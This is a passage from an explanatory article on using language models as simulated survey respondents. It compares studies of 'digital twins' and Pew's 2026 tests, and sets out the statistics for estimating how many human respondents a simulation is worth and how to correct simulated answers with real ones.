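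None of these simulations were given other people's answers to the question they were predicting. To measure what such data would add, Park and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller open model on other participants' answers to the same questions. With interviews and survey answers as input, fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. A version fine-tuned with only demographics as input reached 62.2%. Hundreds of other people's answers to a question therefore helped little unless the model also had detailed information about the person.

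### Digital twins in unfamiliar studies

The General Social Survey covers many of the same subjects as the interviews, which makes it a fairly easy test. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published a dataset for other kinds of test. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over almost two and a half hours, gave a language model most of the answers, and had it predict the rest, which came mainly from classic experiments on biases in judgement. With partial credit for near misses, the model's predictions scored 71.7%, or 88% of the participants' own consistency of 81.7%. Random answers would have scored 59.2%.

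The twins reproduced six of the ten between-group effects that the participants had clearly shown, and two of five within-individual effects. They often failed where people depart from the textbook answer. In one question, a flu kills 10% of those who catch it, and a vaccine against it kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of the twins.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. They also ran the comparisons that the earlier study lacked.

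| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no language model | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| None | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Nearly all the accuracy above chance came from what the language model already knew about people in general. The last step, from 14 facts about a person to over 500 of their answers, added 0.2 points, which is not statistically significant. It did improve the correlation, which measures whether people who score higher than others have twins who also score higher. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate themselves 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only the demographic facts might both answer 3, while twins given the full set of answers might answer 3 and 5. Both pairs are off by one point per person, but only the second pair is in the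 right order.

Newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall, and Centaur did worse. The twins showed a default effect, the tendency to keep a preselected option, strongly in a classic experiment but not at all in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included descriptions of the classic experiment.

Park and colleagues later repeated some of these checks. Their simulations based on demographics matched the model's generic answers 75% of the time and the person's answers 61% of the time. With interviews and survey answers, the figures were 64% and 73%. The difference from Peng and colleagues' results is probably due to the newer model and the choice of questions. Park and colleagues predicted survey answers from other answers to the same survey, while Peng and colleagues asked about subjects that their participants' profiles barely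 covered. A long profile seems to help mainly with questions close to those it contains.

### Polls of twins in 2026

Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) compared members of its own panel with twins simulated by Claude Opus 4.6 on nearly 300 questions. Each twin had a long demographic profile, including past votes, and the person's answers to 71 other questions from 2025 (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026). The twins' results still differed from the real ones by 12 percentage points on average, and by more than 15 points on about 28% of questions.

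Nearly half of the questions had at least one answer that no twin chose. The twins also answered factual questions too accurately. For example, 98% of them correctly identified which of several rights the First Amendment guarantees, compared with 52% of Americans.

Some of the errors came from the passage of time. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) tracks approval of President Trump, which fell from 37% in January 2026 to 34% in April. The twins' answers put approval at 46% both times, close to its real level in early 2025. More questions about each person's background would probably not correct this, because the model lacked evidence of how opinion had changed.

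*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports much smaller errors for a model built without interviews or individual records. On new questions from familiar surveys, about 4.5% of answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. But using the national figure gave an error of 5.6%, so where a national survey exists, most of this accuracy is available without simulation.

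### What a language model is worth in respondents

We can express these errors as the number of randomly chosen people who would give an equally large error. The average answer of Peng and colleagues' twins missed the human average by 0.352 standard deviations. The average of n randomly chosen people has a squared error of 1/n, in squared standard deviations, so a squared error of 0.352² = 0.124 corresponds to about eight people. Peng and colleagues put the number at roughly ten. Pew's twins missed by 12.4 points on average, and a random sample of ten people misses by 12.3 when half the population holds an opinion, so on these questions thousands of twins were about as informative as ten people picked at random.

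Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, formally define this number. Treating 10,000 simulated answers as real would give a margin of error of one percentage point, however wrong the simulation was. To avoid this false precision, their method limits the number of simulated answers to k, chosen so that an interval calculated from k answers reliably contains the true human average. For yes-or-no questions, they show that k can also serve as the number of human respondents the model is worth.

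For a result near 50%, the usual 95% margin of error for k answers is about 98/√k percentage points. If a simulation is 10 points off, 1,000 simulated answers give a margin of 3 points, so the interval excludes the true value. With 96 answers, the margin is 10 points and the interval just includes it. For an error of 20 points, k falls to 24, and for 30 points, to about 11. The simulation's error on a new question is unknown, so a surveyor has to estimate it from earlier questions that people have answered. The less those questions resemble the new one, the less reliable the resulting k is.

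A model's usefulness also varies by topic, as Gao and colleagues' estimates for home ownership and smoking showed. Peng and colleagues' twins tracked individual differences better in studies of personality, cognitive skills and attitudes to technology than in studies of politics or socially desirable behaviour.

### Correcting simulated answers with a few real ones

A simulation that replaces only ten real respondents on its own can still be useful to a researcher who has 100 real answers. The researcher asks the new question of a random sample of people, their simulated twins, and many other twins. The average of the sampled twins' answers minus the average of their human counterparts' answers estimates the simulation's bias. Subtracting this estimate from the average answer of all the twins removes the bias.

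Suppose that 46% of all twins approve of a president. In a sample of 100 people, 35% approve, but 47% of their twins do. The twins overstate approval by 12 points, so the corrected estimate is 46 − 12 = 34%. The sample happened to contain slightly too many people of the approving kind, since 47% of their twins approve, compared with 46% of all twins. The corrected estimate accounts for this, which makes it better than the 35% from the sample alone.

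How much this helps depends on r, the correlation between people's answers and their twins'. Let Y be a person's answer, F the twin's answer, and w the weight the researcher gives the simulation:

estimate = average Y in the sample − w × (average F in the sample − average F of all twins)

The bracket is zero on average, so a fixed w introduces no bias, even if the simulation is badly wrong. With an unlimited number of twins, the last average is exact, and all the uncertainty comes from Y − wF in the sample. If Y and F have the same variance, σ², the variance of the estimate is

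σ² × (1 − 2wr + w²) / n

This is smallest when w = r, where it equals σ² × (1 − r²) / n. An ordinary average of m real answers has a variance of σ²/m. The n real answers are therefore worth

n / (1 − r²)

| Correlation r | What 100 real answers are worth, full subtraction (w = 1) | Best weight (w = r) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 63 | 104 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 133 |
| 0.8 | 250 | 278 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 526 |

With the correlation of 0.2 that Peng and colleagues found, adding twins to a sample of 100 people is equivalent to adding four more people. Subtracting the whole error would then be worse than ignoring the twins, because their individual answers add more noise than information. Park and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 for survey questions with ordered answers, which would make 100 human answers as informative as 169. But that figure is for the attitudes behind the answers, and recorded answers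 usually correlate somewhat less.

People's inconsistency limits the gain. When Park and colleagues' participants answered these questions twice, two weeks apart, their answers correlated at 0.76. If the rest is random, a simulation that predicted everyone's stable views perfectly would correlate with their recorded answers at √0.76 = 0.87, and 100 answers would be worth about 417, the maximum however much language models improve.

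The formula also assumes unlimited twins, but each twin needs a profile of a different person. With 1,000 other profiles and r = 0.8, 100 real answers are worth 239, instead of the 278 they would be worth with unlimited twins. Demographic profiles are cheap, but Park and colleagues paid participants $60 for the interview and first round of surveys, so profiles like theirs make sense only for researchers who will reuse them for many questions. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) compares several corrections of this type for experiments and provides software for dividing a budget between human answers and predictions.

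Huang and colleagues' k depends on how close the simulation's average is to the real one, while this formula depends on how well the simulation distinguishes between people. If simulated answers had exactly the right average but were shuffled at random among the twins, they would be worth a huge number of respondents on their own, but r would be zero and they could not make a real sample more precise under this correction. Answers that were all far too high but ranked people correctly would be worth few respondents on their own, yet they could make a real sample more precise. A developer with no real answers therefore needs the average to be right, while one who can collect a hundred real answers benefits more from a simulation that distinguishes between people.

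### Predicting the effect of a treatment without data

Experiments measure differences between groups, so a bias that is the same in every group cancels out. If simulated respondents overstate support for a policy by 12 points whether or not they have read an argument for it, they can still predict the argument's effect correctly.

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could predict the results of 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. They gave the model a fictional participant's profile, the text one group had read and the question that followed. They then predicted each effect by subtracting one group's average simulated answer from another's. The predictions used no human answers from the experiments, but they correlated at 0.85 with the 476 actual effects and matched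 or surpassed those of human forecasters.

The published version of the study, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, includes 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation stayed high for experiments that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory of published results cannot explain the result. In a second collection of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, the correlation was lower but similar to that of pooled expert forecasts.

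The predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Steve Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, concludes in a commentary that a model may predict which of two messages works better but not whether the difference is tiny or large. *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, from taz, notes that human forecasters exaggerate in the same way. Halving every prediction would make the sizes roughly right on average but leave the correlation with the real effects unchanged, so correlation does not measure this error. A few earlier experiments might be enough to estimate the correction factor.

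Without that adjustment, the exaggeration can lead researchers to recruit too few participants. The number needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so a researcher who expects twice the real effect will recruit a quarter of the people required. Park and colleagues found worse exaggeration in their five experiments, which measured effects relative to the spread of answers. Simulations based on demographics overstated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, compared with 4.9 for simulations based on both interviews and survey answers.

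Simulated respondents are less reliable at predicting more complicated effects. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) reran 156 published experiments with three language models in place of the human participants. The models reproduced 73–81% of the main effects, but only 46–63% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another.

### What people say and what they do

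All the survey results above count a prediction as correct if it matches a person's answer. Park and colleagues' economic games are a partial exception, because participants' choices affected how much they were paid. Detailed self-reports did not help there. The average error was 0.29 with interviews and survey answers, 0.27 with demographics, and 0.28 from simply predicting the average choice in each game. Participants' own choices correlated at 0.90 over two weeks, so they were stable enough to predict. The simulated players leaned towards whatever earned the most money, and knowing more about a person did not reduce this. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may bring out people's values without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

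In the study described in Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes*, 1,511 Serbian adults looked at 56 simulated social media posts and reported whether they would like, share or ignore each one. Predictions by 27 language models matched 70.7% of the responses on average, less than the 79.3% for always guessing the most common response. The best models had some ability to tell likes from dislikes, but the study compared predictions with what people said they would do, so it doesn't show how well the models predict what people actually click on.

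Field experiments record behaviour directly. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) report that language models predicted the conclusions of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy. The results were weaker on topics such as ethnicity and social norms. Predicting an experiment's conclusion is easier than predicting how many people will act, or which people will.

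Correcting a simulation with real survey answers does not close the gap between what people say and what they do. If 70% of residents say they will use a new recycling scheme and 40% do, the corrected estimate approaches 70% as the sample grows. To estimate the 40%, a researcher needs observations of how a sample of residents actually recycle, and r must be the correlation between their simulated and actual behaviour. Such observations usually cost more than survey answers. Park and colleagues propose adding records of behaviour to the profiles, such as a log of what a person does on their computer, collected with their consent.
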